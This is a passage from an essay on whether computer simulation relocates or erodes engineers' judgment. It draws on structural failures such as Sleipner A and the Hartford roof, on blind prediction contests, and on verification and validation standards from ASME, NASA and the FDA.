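A professor of marine engineering told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen the mistake. Wackers replies that it was easy to see only afterward. The designers had filled in the sharp corners of the tricells to shorten the walls, which colleagues considered a smart solution. This change cut the number of elements along each wall from six to four. The elements were skewed by 13 and 26 degrees, and according to the handbook the designers used, results were generally good up to 45 degrees. Wackers concludes that nobody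 made an error at the time.

He is persuasive about how reasonable each step looked, but his own account weakens the conclusion. In the 1970s another of the company's platforms, Statfjord A, had cracked at the tricell corners. The company changed the design and believed it had solved the problem, but its engineers still had more reason to calculate the forces at those corners by hand than almost anywhere else in the structure.

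They could also still do it. Every day of delay cost perhaps $1 million in lost gas income, so the company designed the replacement with the slide-rule methods it had used on its first platforms 20 years earlier. By the time corrected computer results arrived, engineers had designed the whole structure by hand and builders had finished most of it. Sleipner therefore suggests that engineers with a sophisticated program can stop using a skill they still have, as Turkle's architect stopped checking dimensions. It is weak evidence that simulation had destroyed the skill.

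Better simulation helped too. On its first run, the Toronto program predicted that the wall would fail under 62 meters of water, close to the actual 65. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) adds that full-scale tests of eight sections confirmed the cause. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) recommends more teaching of basic structural mechanics and closer coordination between the preliminary design and the large computer analysis. With that coordination, someone would have had a rough figure to check the computer analysis against.

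### The Hartford roof

The Hartford Civic Center roof, which Ferguson cites as a failure of computer analysis, gave its engineers a different kind of warning. During construction it sagged about twice as much as the analysis predicted, and the engineers accepted the difference. The roof, a space frame made of a deep grid of steel bars, collapsed after a snowstorm on January 18, 1978, a few hours after a basketball crowd had left. HPAC Engineering's *The Computer in Engineering* attributes the collapse to an oversimplified computer model. Long bars in the top layer, which the snow compressed lengthwise, had much less bracing against buckling than the model assumed. The engineers didn't need a hand calculation to catch this error, because the measured sag already contradicted the analysis.

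### A second person

Of the 67 errors in Hanson's interviews, a second person found 39, and the engineers who made the other 28 caught them themselves. Hanson warns that these figures may exaggerate the value of review, because most of the engineers he interviewed were experienced people who spend much of their time checking others' work, and people prefer not to talk about their own mistakes. He still takes the result as clear evidence for having someone else look at every design.

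*Checking Models in Structural Design* distinguishes three ways to catch a gross error: designers can recheck their own work, another engineer can check the details independently, or someone can review the design as a whole. An independent check is most useful when the checker works out the answer separately. A checker who only opens the same model and confirms that the program ran properly will miss the same snowdrift load that the designer left out.

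Sleipner had reviewers, and Collins and colleagues describe its quality assurance as expensive and very formal. But the outside verifier, Veritec, saw only the documents that the client, Statoil, selected for it. Veritec expressed concern about irregular elements in the mesh. The designers had two consultants review the mesh and corrected some elements in other parts of the structure, but they left the ones in the tricells unchanged. Nobody outside the team seems to have recalculated the force in the wall before the accident. When SINTEF did so afterward with different software, it got much higher forces. A second program with a different mesh could therefore have exposed the error, as could a hand check.

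STRUCTURE magazine (2014) calls peer review a "powerful mistake-finding tool" but notes that it usually comes late, when changes cost more. The British structural engineer Alfred Pugsley proposed giving the chief designer of an unusual structure a "sparring partner," another senior engineer who follows the design as it develops and argues about its main assumptions. At Sleipner, a sparring partner could have asked why the team was using fewer elements in a part of the structure that had cracked before.

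A sparring partner needs at least as much judgment as the designer. The arrangement makes better use of experienced engineers but does not reduce the need for them. Hanson's 2020 paper also argues that reviewers and the engineers who produce a design should share the responsibility and the work of checking it.

### What people can learn without long calculation

Hanson's trial suggests that students can learn part of the skill much faster than through the long hand calculation Huston describes. To make room for the checks, Hanson halved the four lectures on the force method, a laborious way of solving indeterminate structures by hand. The next class was better at spotting unreasonable answers. This supports MacLeod, who puts questioning a model ahead of doing the calculations.

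However, Hanson reduced only the long, exact hand calculations. His students still had seven lectures on approximate methods and worked out a rough answer for most of their homework problems. His results do not cover students who never calculate by hand.

Even after training, students trailed practicing engineers by more than 20 points in picking the right answer. Some of that gap may come from the engineers' degrees, but experience probably accounts for much of it, since it was behind 22 of the 87 cases in the interviews. Experience also helps an engineer decide what to check. Almost any graduate could multiply a water pressure by half the length of a wall, but at Sleipner someone first had to choose that wall from several thousand locations. Hanson's test does not measure this ability, because each question specifies which result to examine.

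## What must an engineer decide before a simulation can run?

Before a simulation can run, and so before Hanson's checks apply, an engineer must decide how to simplify the structure, what supports it, how to divide it into elements and how its material behaves. The Hartford roof showed that a program can correctly analyze a model that misrepresents the real structure. These decisions are the strongest support for the claim that simulation relocates judgment, because the engineer still has to make them.

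### A stool with a fourth leg

*Design Calculations & Real Behaviour* (Serban, 2013) retells a puzzle by Edmund Hambly, a past president of Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers. A man weighing 600 newtons, about 135 pounds, sits in the middle of a three-legged stool. The designer should expect each leg to carry a third of his weight, or 200 newtons. A fourth leg seems to make the designer's job easier, since each leg should then carry a quarter, or 150 newtons.

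That is true only on a perfect floor. May and Johnson explain that if one leg is slightly short, it carries nothing. The leg diagonally opposite carries nothing either, because nothing would balance its push and the seat would tip. The other two legs each carry half the man's weight, or 300 newtons, so adding a fourth leg has raised the largest force on any leg by half.

The gap under a short leg can be tiny. Wooden legs 45 centimeters long and 3 centimeters square would shorten by only about 0.015 millimeters under 300 newtons. If the seat is rigid, a leg that is 0.03 millimeters too short, less than the thickness of a sheet of paper, never presses on the floor. A program that assumes four equal legs and a flat floor will report 150 newtons per leg, to any number of digits. It will report 300 only if the engineer thinks of the gap and includes it in the model.

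Whether the wrong answer matters depends on how the legs behave at their limit. Suppose each can carry exactly 150 newtons. Ductile legs, such as soft metal ones, squash slightly at that load but keep supporting it, so the two loaded legs shorten until the other two touch the floor and all four carry 150 newtons. Brittle legs would break before the other two could share the load, and slender ones would buckle and lose their strength. A stool with brittle or slender legs needs 300 newtons of strength in each leg, or 1,200 in total, while a three-legged stool needs only 600 in total.

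Heyman, in *Skeletons*, applies this reasoning to a four-legged table. A computer's answer is one possible state of the table, but it is wrong as a description of the table because there is no single "actual" state that anyone could calculate. For ductile structures, a possible state is enough. According to plastic theory, if the engineer can find one set of forces that balances the load without exceeding the strength anywhere, the structure will stand, provided nothing buckles first.

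For one roof beam, modeled with clamped ends and no drift, a program calculates bending moments of 15,000 foot-pounds at each end and 7,500 in the middle. If the beam and its connections are ductile and can carry 11,250 throughout, the ends will yield, the middle will carry the difference, and the beam will hold. If the connections are really hinges, the ends can't carry any moment and the middle must carry all 22,500.

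May and Johnson also describe a frame in which realistic changes to the assumptions, particularly about the supports, change a column's bend from an S shape to a C shape. A column bent into a C buckles more easily, so the engineer can't rely on ductility to make up for a wrong assumption. An engineer therefore has to know what kind of failure is possible before deciding how carefully to model the supports.

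### Can students draw the forces?

Analyzing the stool starts with a free-body diagram, a sketch of an object separated from its surroundings, with an arrow for each force acting on it. In *Student difficulties in structural distillation tasks*, Field, Burvill and Weir (2003) tested about 300 second-year students at Monash University and the University of Melbourne, all of whom had studied the balance of forces the year before. Most of the seven short tests showed a familiar object, such as a doorstop or a wrench, and asked students to draw the forces on it without giving their sizes. No test had a success rate above 5 percent at either university.

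In the most common answer to the doorstop problem, students drew two forces that canceled each other but didn't line up, so the doorstop's arm would have spun. When the researchers set the same problem the next year, 10 percent of the Melbourne students got it right.

In the students' earlier courses, problems had usually shown where the forces acted, so students only had to set up and solve equations. The algebra could hide a misunderstanding, since a force drawn in the wrong direction comes out negative and the student just reverses it. Field and colleagues also suggest that students had learned to see horizontal and vertical components instead of whole forces, fell back on intuition in a five-minute test, and had forgotten material studied at least five months earlier.

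The marking was strict, with no credit for a partly correct diagram, so the scores understate what students understood. The researchers say that experienced engineers don't have this difficulty, but they didn't test any. Still, the result fits Gainsburg's finding that coursework gives students almost no practice in building models. Learning to calculate by hand had not taught these students the step that matters most under the relocation claim. Software would not have helped them either, since the user has to specify the forces and supports.

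### Which numbers to ignore

After settling the shape, supports and loads, the engineer chooses the elements. One of the simpler flat elements has four corners and edges that always stay straight. A beam's edges curve when it bends, so a row of these elements can follow it only by distorting in ways the real beam doesn't, which makes the model too stiff. If a single layer of square elements fills the whole depth of a steel beam, the computed bending is about a third too small. If each element is twice as long as it is deep, it is more than 60 percent too small. Elements with extra points along their edges can curve, and many programs offer corrected versions of the simple ones, so the engineer needs to know which kind the program is using.

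Using smaller elements usually brings the result closer to the exact solution of the model. But at a sharp internal corner, such as the corner of a rectangular notch, the computed stress keeps rising as the elements shrink, because the equations for an elastic material (one that springs back fully when unloaded) make the stress there infinite. Near the corner of a right-angled notch, the stress is proportional to *r*^−0.455, where *r* is the distance from the corner. Halving the element size halves the distance at which the program samples the stress, which multiplies the computed peak by 2^0.455, or about 1.37.

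Suppose a simulation of a notched steel bracket gives a peak stress of 100 megapascals with 4-millimeter elements. The peak will rise to about 137 with 2-millimeter elements, 188 with 1-millimeter elements and 258 with half-millimeter elements. Common structural steel yields at about 250, so whether the bracket passes depends on the element size. The computed sag barely changes across these meshes.

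Real corners are slightly rounded, and ductile steel yields a little at the corner and passes load to the material around it. Under a steady load, the engineer can usually ignore the peak stress there and read the stress a short distance away, where it settles as the mesh is refined. If the load repeats millions of times, or the material is brittle, a crack may start there, and the engineer must model the corner's real radius.

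A poor mesh kept engineers from seeing a real force at Sleipner A, but refining the mesh at a sharp corner produces a stress that doesn't exist. Engineers who trust every red spot on the screen will add unnecessary steel, but if they learn to dismiss red spots at corners, they may overlook one that marks a real crack.

### Materials, turbulence and wind

To simulate steel under ordinary loads, an engineer needs little more than its stiffness. To predict failure, the engineer must also choose rules for when the steel yields and how it tears, and decide whether to treat it as equally strong in every direction. Simulating concrete requires a tensile strength and a fracture energy, which is the energy it takes to open a crack of a given area. Engineers often know only the compressive strength and estimate the rest from published formulas.

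In CFD the equivalent choice is often the turbulence model. Air swirls at scales far smaller than most meshes can capture, so engineers add equations that approximate the swirls' average effect. *Aerodynamic Prediction of High-Lift Configuration Using k-(v^2)-ω Turbulence Model* (2021) compared several of these models on a four-part wing section designed for extra lift. With two of the models, the predicted maximum lift depended noticeably on the mesh. Another matched the experiment well, except on the coarse mesh at negative angles to the airflow.

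*Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases* (2022) reports that, for a simpler wing section, uncertainty from the turbulence model exceeded the mesh error in most runs. Once the mesh was fine enough to capture the flow, refining it further did not reduce that uncertainty. An engineer who uses all the available computing resources to refine the mesh may therefore be reducing the smaller error.

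The engineer also has to specify how the air enters the model. Wind is faster higher up. By a common approximation for lightly built-up land, its speed grows with the fifth root of the height, so a wind of 20 meters per second at a height of 10 meters is about 26 at 40 meters. Pressure grows with the square of the speed, so an engineer who enters 20 at every height will underestimate the pressure at 40 meters by about 43 percent.

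### The Toronto slab

Blind prediction contests show how much these decisions matter. Organizers describe a physical test, and specialists submit predictions before anyone in the contest knows the result.

Michael Collins, who had studied the Sleipner failure, helped organize the Toronto contest. *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) describes the test piece, which represented a strip of a concrete slab 4 meters thick, with a span of 19 meters. The side without stirrups, the upright steel bars that resist shear, failed at 685 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 70 tonnes. Half of the 66 entries were 1.5 to 5.5 times too high.

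Building codes differed as widely. The Canadian code and the American highway bridge code gave 675 kilonewtons, while the American building code of 2014 gave 2,615. Its formula dated essentially from 1963 and came from tests on beams with an average effective depth of 34 centimeters. Cracks open wider in a thicker slab and their rough faces grip each other less, so the concrete fails at a lower stress. The American code now includes this effect. The old formula was simple enough to use by hand, so an engineer could have made this gross error without a simulation.

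*Prediction of Shear Failure of Large Beam Based on Fracture Mechanics*, by Cervenka, Cervenka and colleagues, describes a contest entry that they say won with a prediction of 745 kilonewtons, 9 percent too high. The organizers had supplied only the concrete's compressive strength, so the team estimated the other properties from published relations. It used its experience with earlier tests to choose the element size.

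After the contest, the team reran its model with four element sizes and two element types, and the answers ranged from 603 to 906 kilonewtons. The contest's standard for a good prediction was 10 percent either way, so the same specialists would have missed it with some of the meshes they might have used.

Xu, Dönmez and colleagues (2023), in *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test*, conclude that contests to predict a beam's failure load are "essentially a lottery." They studied a 2021 contest at the University of California, Berkeley, which had 59 entrants and a winning prediction 2.7 percent off. They computed the failure load of the side without stirrups using three plausible sets of values for the concrete's tensile strength and fracture energy, all with the same compressive strength. The results were 511, 673 and 884 kilonewtons, while the real beam failed at about 494.

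Xu and colleagues' best estimate of the chance of getting within 2.7 percent is 0.9 percent. If all 59 entrants had that chance independently, the chance that at least one would come that close is about 41 percent. Winning is therefore weak evidence that a method works. Xu and colleagues also say that the Toronto winner used a simple cross-section analysis without fracture mechanics, which conflicts with Cervenka and colleagues' account.

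Missing data can't explain the whole spread at Toronto, though. Xu and colleagues' highest answer was 1.7 times their lowest, while at Toronto the highest entry, 3,773 kilonewtons, was 15 times the lowest, 250. The 17 earlier strips that Collins and colleagues compared with this one show that thick slabs lose strength in a regular, predictable way. An engineer with no way to know this concrete's fracture energy could still have known that 4 meters was far outside the range of the old formula.

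### Metal plates and aircraft

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, has run similar contests on tearing metal. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge*, an overview by Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, reports that in 2012, 13 teams predicted how a crack would run through a steel plate with a slot and several holes. Even the real plates broke in two different ways, because of small differences in where the holes had been drilled.

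The 2014 challenge used a titanium sheet and attracted 14 teams. In *The second Sandia Fracture Challenge*, Boyce, Kramer and colleagues (2016) were surprised that several teams got the easiest part wrong, which was how the sheet stretches before any permanent damage. Their models were more than 10 percent too stiff, mostly because the teams had not let the sheet turn freely on the pins that held it. The ends of the roof beam involve the same choice between a hinge and a clamp. Four teams also predicted a wrong crack path in at least one of the two tests.

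One team added up the forces at the supports incorrectly, submitted a peak force about a tenth of the real one, and noticed only after the deadline. Multiplying the metal's strength by the area left between the cuts would probably have exposed the mistake. In the slower test, 12 of the other 13 teams overestimated the peak, by up to 23 percent.

The third challenge used a 3D-printed steel bar with internal cavities. *The third Sandia fracture challenge* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, 2019) reports that all 21 teams predicted the right crack path and that 19 predicted the load early in the test to within 10 percent. Late in the test, when the bar was tearing, the predicted loads ranged from 0 to 9 kilonewtons, while the measured load was 6.5. Only two teams stayed within the experimental range throughout, and both had carefully fitted detailed material models and used small elements.

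Choosing the right kind of model was not enough. One of those two teams and another team made nearly identical choices on paper. Both modeled strength as varying with direction and the response as depending on loading speed, and both used the same type of hardening rule and the same three kinds of test data. For a point late in the test, one predicted a force of 7.2 kilonewtons and the other 2.2.

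The overview of the three challenges attributes part of the improvement to returning teams, which suggests that people can learn this kind of judgment by comparing their predictions with measurements. The third test was also simpler, with straightforward supports and only one way for the bar to break. Some teams still misread the questions or made clerical errors.

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) has run workshops on predicting aircraft drag since 2001. *Summary of Data from the First AIAA CFD Drag Prediction Workshop* (Levy, Zickuhr and colleagues, 2002) reports that no type of mesh or turbulence model was more accurate than the others, and that the results scattered more than desired. Most fell within a band of about plus or minus 40 drag counts. One count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001, and a cruising airliner has very roughly 300 counts.

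Organizers later tried to isolate the causes of the scatter. For the fifth workshop, they supplied a common series of meshes, from 0.64 million to 138 million cells (*Summary of Data from the Fifth AIAA CFD Drag Prediction Workshop*). The seventh, in 2022, covered a harder problem, air that breaks away from the wing behind a shock wave (Keye, Brodersen and Melber-Wilkending, 2024, *Summary of DLR Results from the Seventh AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop*). For the eighth, scheduled for June 2026, the AIAA set up a working group called "Source of Scatter," so the causes were still unresolved after 25 years.

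### Does scatter show judgment or a lack of it?

If calculation settled these choices, teams with the same data would have reached nearly the same answers. In that sense, the scatter in their predictions supports the claim that simulation relocates judgment. Boyce and colleagues attribute several of the teams' differences to engineering judgment, along with the time and software each team had. But judgment means deciding well, and most of the widely scattered predictions must be wrong because a test has only one result.

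The direction of the errors helps to separate bad luck from bad judgment. If nobody measured a property, guesses about it should fall on both sides of the true value. The stiffness errors in the 2014 challenge all fell on the same side, and they came from the way teams modeled the pins, a mistake an engineer can avoid without extra data. The large overestimates at Toronto were probably errors of judgment too, since the old American formula leaves out the effect of thickness.

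None of these contests compared engineers trained on hand calculations with engineers trained on software, so they can't show whether judgment has declined. The entrants were also mostly specialists, and the organizers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems. Engineers in ordinary practice may know less about fracture, but they also face fewer problems like these.

The contests also leave out part of the skill, because they reward the single closest number. A designer who doesn't know the concrete's fracture energy can run the model with high and low values and design for the worse result. To do that, the designer has to judge how uncertain the answer is, which even specialists often can't do well. In the third Sandia challenge, 12 of the 21 teams gave uncertainty ranges for their predictions. Only 3 of the 40 load ranges they submitted had a width within 10 percent of that in the real tests.

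A designer can also choose a structure that is easier to predict. Collins and colleagues found that a minimum amount of vertical steel stops thick slabs from losing strength as they get deeper. In Xu and colleagues' simulations of the Berkeley beam, the three guesses about the concrete gave errors of 3, 36 and 79 percent on the side without stirrups, and 3, 10 and 14 percent on the side with them. An engineer who adds stirrups therefore doesn't need to know the fracture energy as precisely.

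## Can formal checks replace an engineer's judgment of a model?

The teams in the blind contests learned how far off their predictions were when the organizers broke a slab or tore a plate. Practicing engineers usually have to decide whether to trust a model before anyone has built the thing it represents. Professional societies and government agencies have written procedures to make that decision depend less on one person's instinct. Verification means checking that the software solved the model's equations correctly. Validation means checking against measurements that the model represents reality well enough for its intended use. The standards use "validation" only for this practical check, though some philosophers of science doubt that anyone can validate a model in a strict sense.

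### Three meshes

Engineers verify the software by running it on problems with known exact answers, and they verify each calculation by estimating how much error the mesh has introduced.

Suppose an engineer computes the drag coefficient of a streamlined vehicle, which measures air resistance adjusted for the vehicle's size and speed. Three meshes, each twice as fine as the last, give 0.3200, 0.3080 and 0.3050. *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, by the NPARC Alliance, a US government partnership that maintains flow software, explains how to estimate the remaining error. The method assumes the error is proportional to *h*^*p*, where *h* is the size of the mesh cells and *p* is the order of convergence. Halving the cell size then divides both the error and the change between successive results by 2^*p*.

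Here the result changes by 0.0120 between the coarse and medium meshes and by 0.0030 between the medium and fine ones. The ratio of these changes is 4, or 2², so *p* is 2. Each refinement cuts the error to a quarter, so the change of 0.0030 is three quarters of the medium mesh's error, and the remaining quarter, 0.0010, is the fine mesh's error. The estimated result on an infinitely fine mesh is 0.3050 − 0.0010, or 0.3040.

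The engineer can report this as a grid convergence index, which Patrick Roache proposed as a uniform way to report mesh error. The index is the estimated error of the fine mesh, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.25 and divided by the result. Here it is 1.25 × 0.0010 / 0.3050, or about 0.4 percent. With only two meshes, the engineer would have to assume the order instead of measuring it, and the recommended safety factor of 3 would raise the index to about 1 percent.

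Real cases seldom match theory this closely. In NPARC's example of an engine inlet, the order was 1.79, while the theoretical value was 2. Phillips and Roy (2014) note that the extrapolation is accurate only when the meshes are fine enough. For many flow problems that may mean an error as small as 0.1 percent, according to a 1998 review that Lockard cites. The fine mesh in the drag example has an error of about 0.3 percent, so an engineer who found an order of exactly 2 might have done so by chance.

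The same arithmetic also reveals the false stress at a sharp corner. In the notched bracket, the peak stress rose from 137 to 188 to 258 megapascals as the elements shrank. The changes are 51 and 70, which give an order of about −0.46. A negative order means that the result is diverging, so even an engineer who had never heard of the corner problem would learn not to trust the number. The calculation can't determine whether a crack could start there.

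### One measurement

Suppose a wind-tunnel test of the same shape gives a drag coefficient of 0.3150. The engineer can compare this with the simulated value of 0.3050 using V&V 20, a standard for fluid flow and heat transfer. ASME (2026) describes the standard as a way to quantify accuracy for one variable at one tested point. The comparison error is the simulated value minus the measured one, or −0.0100.

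Some of that gap may come from things the engineer already knows to be uncertain. Say the uncertainty is 0.001 from the mesh, 0.003 from inputs such as the air speed, and 0.004 from the measurement. If these are independent, the engineer adds their squares and takes the square root:

√(0.001² + 0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.0051

The error from the model's equations and simplifications is probably within 0.0051 of −0.0100, so the model likely underestimates the drag by between 0.005 and 0.015.

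A finer mesh won't close the gap, since the extrapolated value of 0.3040 is farther from the measurement. The engineer should look instead at the turbulence model or at details left out of the shape. The coarsest mesh comes closest to the wind tunnel, at 0.3200, because its mesh error of 0.0160 is opposite in sign to the model's error and slightly larger. An engineer who chose the mesh that best matched the test would choose the one with the largest mesh error, and the match could disappear on the next shape.

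The gap is about 3 percent of the measured drag. That may be acceptable for ranking two similar shapes, if the model is wrong by about the same amount for both, but not for guaranteeing a vehicle's fuel consumption.

Engineers often turn the comparison into a pass-or-fail test by checking whether the gap is within the combined uncertainty times a coverage factor. With a factor of 2, the limit is 0.0102 and this model narrowly passes. With a factor of 1.73, which some engineers use instead, the limit is 0.0088 and it fails. A pass means only that the gap is too small, given the uncertainty, to show that the model is wrong. If the measurement uncertainty were 0.010 instead of 0.004, the combined uncertainty would be 0.0105 and the model would pass with either factor, so less accurate wind tunnel measurements can make it easier for a model to pass.

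### Grading the evidence

One mesh study and one measurement cover a small part of what an engineer needs to know about a model, so several organizations have written frameworks for grading all the evidence together. In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2007), Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano describe the framework they developed at Sandia National Laboratories. They had heard people say they trusted a particular scientist so much that any simulation by that person must be right. Oberkampf and colleagues accept that skilled people add enormous value but argue that such rare individuals can't carry the whole analysis of something as dangerous as a nuclear reactor.

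Their model scores six elements from 0 to 3: the geometry, the physics, the checking of the code, the checking of the calculation, validation, and the treatment of uncertainty. The description of level 0 begins "Judgment only" for every element. At level 3, independent reviewers have examined the work. The drag study could reach level 2 for checking the calculation if someone else had checked the input and output and the work had received some peer review. Level 3 would also require someone to reproduce the important simulations independently.

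Oberkampf and colleagues recommend against combining the scores, although they found that senior reviewers press for a single figure. Their sample project scores 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The average, 0.8, doesn't show that the two elements scored 0 rest on judgment alone. If people insist on a summary, Oberkampf and colleagues suggest always giving the lowest and highest scores beside the average.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) applies to a wider range of models. Staff first place a model on a grid according to its influence on a decision and the consequences of getting that decision wrong. A model that supplies the only evidence for a decision that could cause minor injuries falls in the red zone, where the standard should apply in full. Validation is scored from 0 to 4. A model gets a 2 if its results compare well with data from a sufficiently similar system, and a 4 only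 if they compare well with the real system in its real environment, over its full range of operation.

ASME's V&V 40 uses a similar idea of risk for medical devices, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The guidance has nine steps. Manufacturers state the question, the model's role in answering it and the risk of relying on the model. Then they plan the evidence and explain why it should be enough, carry out the plan, and justify the model again in light of the results before writing a report. The FDA expanded V&V 40 partly because, as *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* notes, the standard assumed a comparison with a single bench test, which doesn't suit a simulated group of patients.

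| Framework | Current edition | Used for | How it grades evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASME V&V 10 | 2019, reaffirmed 2025 | Solid mechanics | A process to follow, with no score |
| ASME V&V 20 | 2009, reaffirmed 2021 | Fluid flow and heat transfer | An estimated error at each tested point |
| ASME V&V 40 | 2018 | Medical devices | 23 factors, each with two to four levels |
| NASA-STD-7009B | 2024 | NASA's models of all kinds | 11 factors, scored 0 to 4 |
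| Sandia maturity model | 2007, with later versions | First used for nuclear weapons | Six elements, scored 0 to 3 |
| FDA guidance | 2023 | Physics-based models of devices | Eight kinds of evidence, with levels the manufacturer may define |

ASME has added "uncertainty quantification" to the name of its series, now called VVUQ. According to Sandia National Laboratories, ASME's two general standards take different approaches. V&V 20 mostly concerns a single true value that engineers don't know exactly, such as the drag above, so they take the difference between the computed and measured values. V&V 10 puts more weight on results that vary naturally from one specimen to the next, so engineers compare the whole spread of computed results with the spread of measured ones.

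### A plate for a broken rib

Surgeons can hold a broken rib together with a titanium plate. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies V&V 40 to a plate with eight screw holes. The paper's model reproduces a standard bench test in which rollers bend the plate by 10 millimeters.

Park and Lee considered two ways a manufacturer might use the model. The manufacturer might add holes to the plate and rely on simulation alone to show that the new version performs as well, or it might introduce plates already curved to fit a rib and use simulation to support physical tests. Under V&V 40, the risk of using a model depends on its influence on the decision and on the consequences of a wrong decision. Park and Lee rated the consequences as medium in both cases, because a failed plate could injure the patient or require another operation.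 They rated the model's influence as high for the extra holes and medium for the curved plates, so the model had to come within 5 percent of the tests for the extra holes but only within 10 percent for the curved plates.

Park and Lee bent five real plates and discarded one result because the plate had slipped. The measured stiffness averaged 57.65 newtons per millimeter, and the model gave 58.90, which is 2.2 percent too high. The model's other four predictions were also within 5 percent of the measurements, the worst being the force at 10 millimeters, which was 4.7 percent too low. The model then predicted that extra holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2 percent. Park and Lee did not test a plate with extra holes, and they say a physical test would complement the prediction. The predicted change is much smaller than the model's error, so the conclusion depends on the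 model being wrong by about the same amount with and without the extra holes. Engineers have to judge whether that is true, and it seems reasonable for such similar plates.

Park and Lee made other judgments in producing these figures. They tried several values for the friction between plate and rollers and kept 0.1, which they said matched the experiments best. They therefore used the same measurements to adjust the model and then to test it. Their figures suggest that 0.15 would have matched about as well. They also left friction out of the uncertainty calculation, although raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 changed the force at 10 millimeters from 9 percent too low to 1 percent too low. They set the numerical uncertainty to zero without estimating it.

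Park and Lee also compared each error with the combined uncertainty, using the coverage factor of 1.73. Stiffness, the related structural stiffness, and the plate's yield force all passed. Bending strength and the force at 10 millimeters fell outside the limit, but they accepted the model because both were within 5 percent of the test results.

Bending strength is just the yield force multiplied by a fixed length of 8 millimeters, so the two should pass or fail together. They don't because the published table gives bending strength a measurement uncertainty of 4.5, when the uncertainty for the yield force implies about 12.3. With the larger value, both would pass. The mistake doesn't change the study's conclusion, and a reader can find it only because Park and Lee published each component of the uncertainty.

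### What the procedure leaves open

An engineer applying V&V 40 first has to decide what the model is for. At a January 2024 webinar, FDA staff advised manufacturers not to ask something as broad as whether a device is safe. They suggested asking, for example, whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst loading it is likely to meet. But the engineer still has to decide what the worst loading is, and a model can pass every later check even if the chosen case is too mild.

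Rating the consequences also takes judgment. Park and Lee rated a second operation as a medium consequence, but a surgeon might call chest surgery on an injured patient serious. A higher rating would have required stronger evidence from the same model. At NASA, many models fall into a yellow zone, where project managers and an independent technical authority decide whether the standard applies. So managers with a budget and schedule to protect help decide how much checking a model needs.

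An engineer must also choose which test to compare the model with. Rib plates flex slightly with every breath, thousands of times a day, and a single slow bend shows little about whether they will eventually crack, so Park and Lee limit their claims to the bench test. Makers of artificial knees face a similar problem with the tibial tray, the metal part fixed to the top of the shin bone. They use simulation to find which tray size has the highest stress and fatigue-test only that one. ASTM (2019), a standards organization, reports that at one laboratory the computed stress was 6.8 percent below the measured stress at one point on the tray and 3.1 percent above it at another. If the stresses in two sizes differ by only a few percent, the makers may therefore test the wrong one. ASTM also warns that loads in the body generally differ from those in the test.

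The formulas help least when engineers use a model beyond the conditions they tested. The drag comparison applies to one shape at one air speed. ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025) calls the tested conditions the validation domain. Outside it, engineers have no measurement to compare with the model's result. The National Academies describe statistical methods that combine simulations, observations and expert judgment to estimate the uncertainty of such predictions, so even these mathematical methods may include personal judgment.

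NASA's standard for models and simulations grew partly out of the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage from a piece of foam that had struck its wing, using a program calibrated on much smaller debris. Under the current standard, that use would get a low score because it was so different from the program's previous uses. Someone would still have had to decide whether the low score justified inspecting the wing.

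### Paperwork or open reasoning?

Critics say that organizations can follow these schemes without learning whether their predictions are any good. In *Trustworthiness in simulation*, a post on his simulation software company's blog, Szabó argues that the ASME and NASA standards require evidence of a process but not of accuracy. He says compliance therefore creates an "illusion of trustworthiness." He wants engineers to report an estimated error for each quantity that matters, for example that a spacecraft's safety margins are accurate to within 3 percent. His company would benefit if customers demanded this, but he has a point about NASA's scores, which don't include such an estimate. V&V 20 does produce one, but only at the tested points.

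A NASA software handbook notes that six requirements in an earlier edition of the agency's standard began with "Shall document" and required only documentation. A team that had done no validation could comply by documenting that it had done none.

Formal quality assurance did not prevent the loss of Sleipner A either. A proper mesh study of the wall that failed would probably have exposed the error, but someone would first have had to decide to study that wall.

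Defenders reply that the paperwork makes judgment visible, so other people can argue with it. Swiler and Knupp's *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* describes the Sandia model as a communication tool that must include a discussion of the supporting evidence. *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, by Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, calls it "an expert elicitation tool," a structured way of collecting what experts think. Oberkampf and colleagues found that people doing an assessment often didn't know many of the concepts in it and learned them as they worked. Sharing the results also started conversations with decision makers that would not have happened otherwise.

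On this view, a statement that a team did no validation is useful because a confident presentation would have hidden that fact from a manager. Scores can also restrict how people use a model. *Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep* concluded from such an assessment that its model was credible only for low- to medium-risk uses.

The reply is persuasive when the reader has enough judgment to question the entries. Brent Craven of the FDA told the webinar that justifying a model's credibility is sometimes "somewhat subjective," and that V&V 40 doesn't prescribe a way to quantify it. A reviewer who only confirms that every box is filled would have missed the friction coefficient in the rib study. These schemes can let one experienced reviewer see in an hour what a team spent months deciding, but they may also lead an organization to believe that it needs fewer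 experienced reviewers.

It is unclear whether these frameworks improve predictions. No study seems to have compared similar teams working with and without one. Oberkampf and colleagues expect accuracy to rise with the scores in most cases, but warn that users often mistake a higher score for a more accurate prediction. In their example, a team discovers that variation in weld strength has a large effect on a component. The team's uncertainty score rises from 0 to 1. Its predictions are no more accurate, but the decision maker now knows that weld strength has a large effect.

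The blind contests give some indirect evidence. In the third Sandia challenge, the most accurate teams had done careful fitting and fine meshing, which would score well under most frameworks. But an assessor working from written descriptions might have given similar scores to the two teams whose nearly identical methods produced very different forces. The teams' trouble in estimating their own uncertainty also matters for V&V 20, because its comparison is only as reliable as the uncertainties that go into it.

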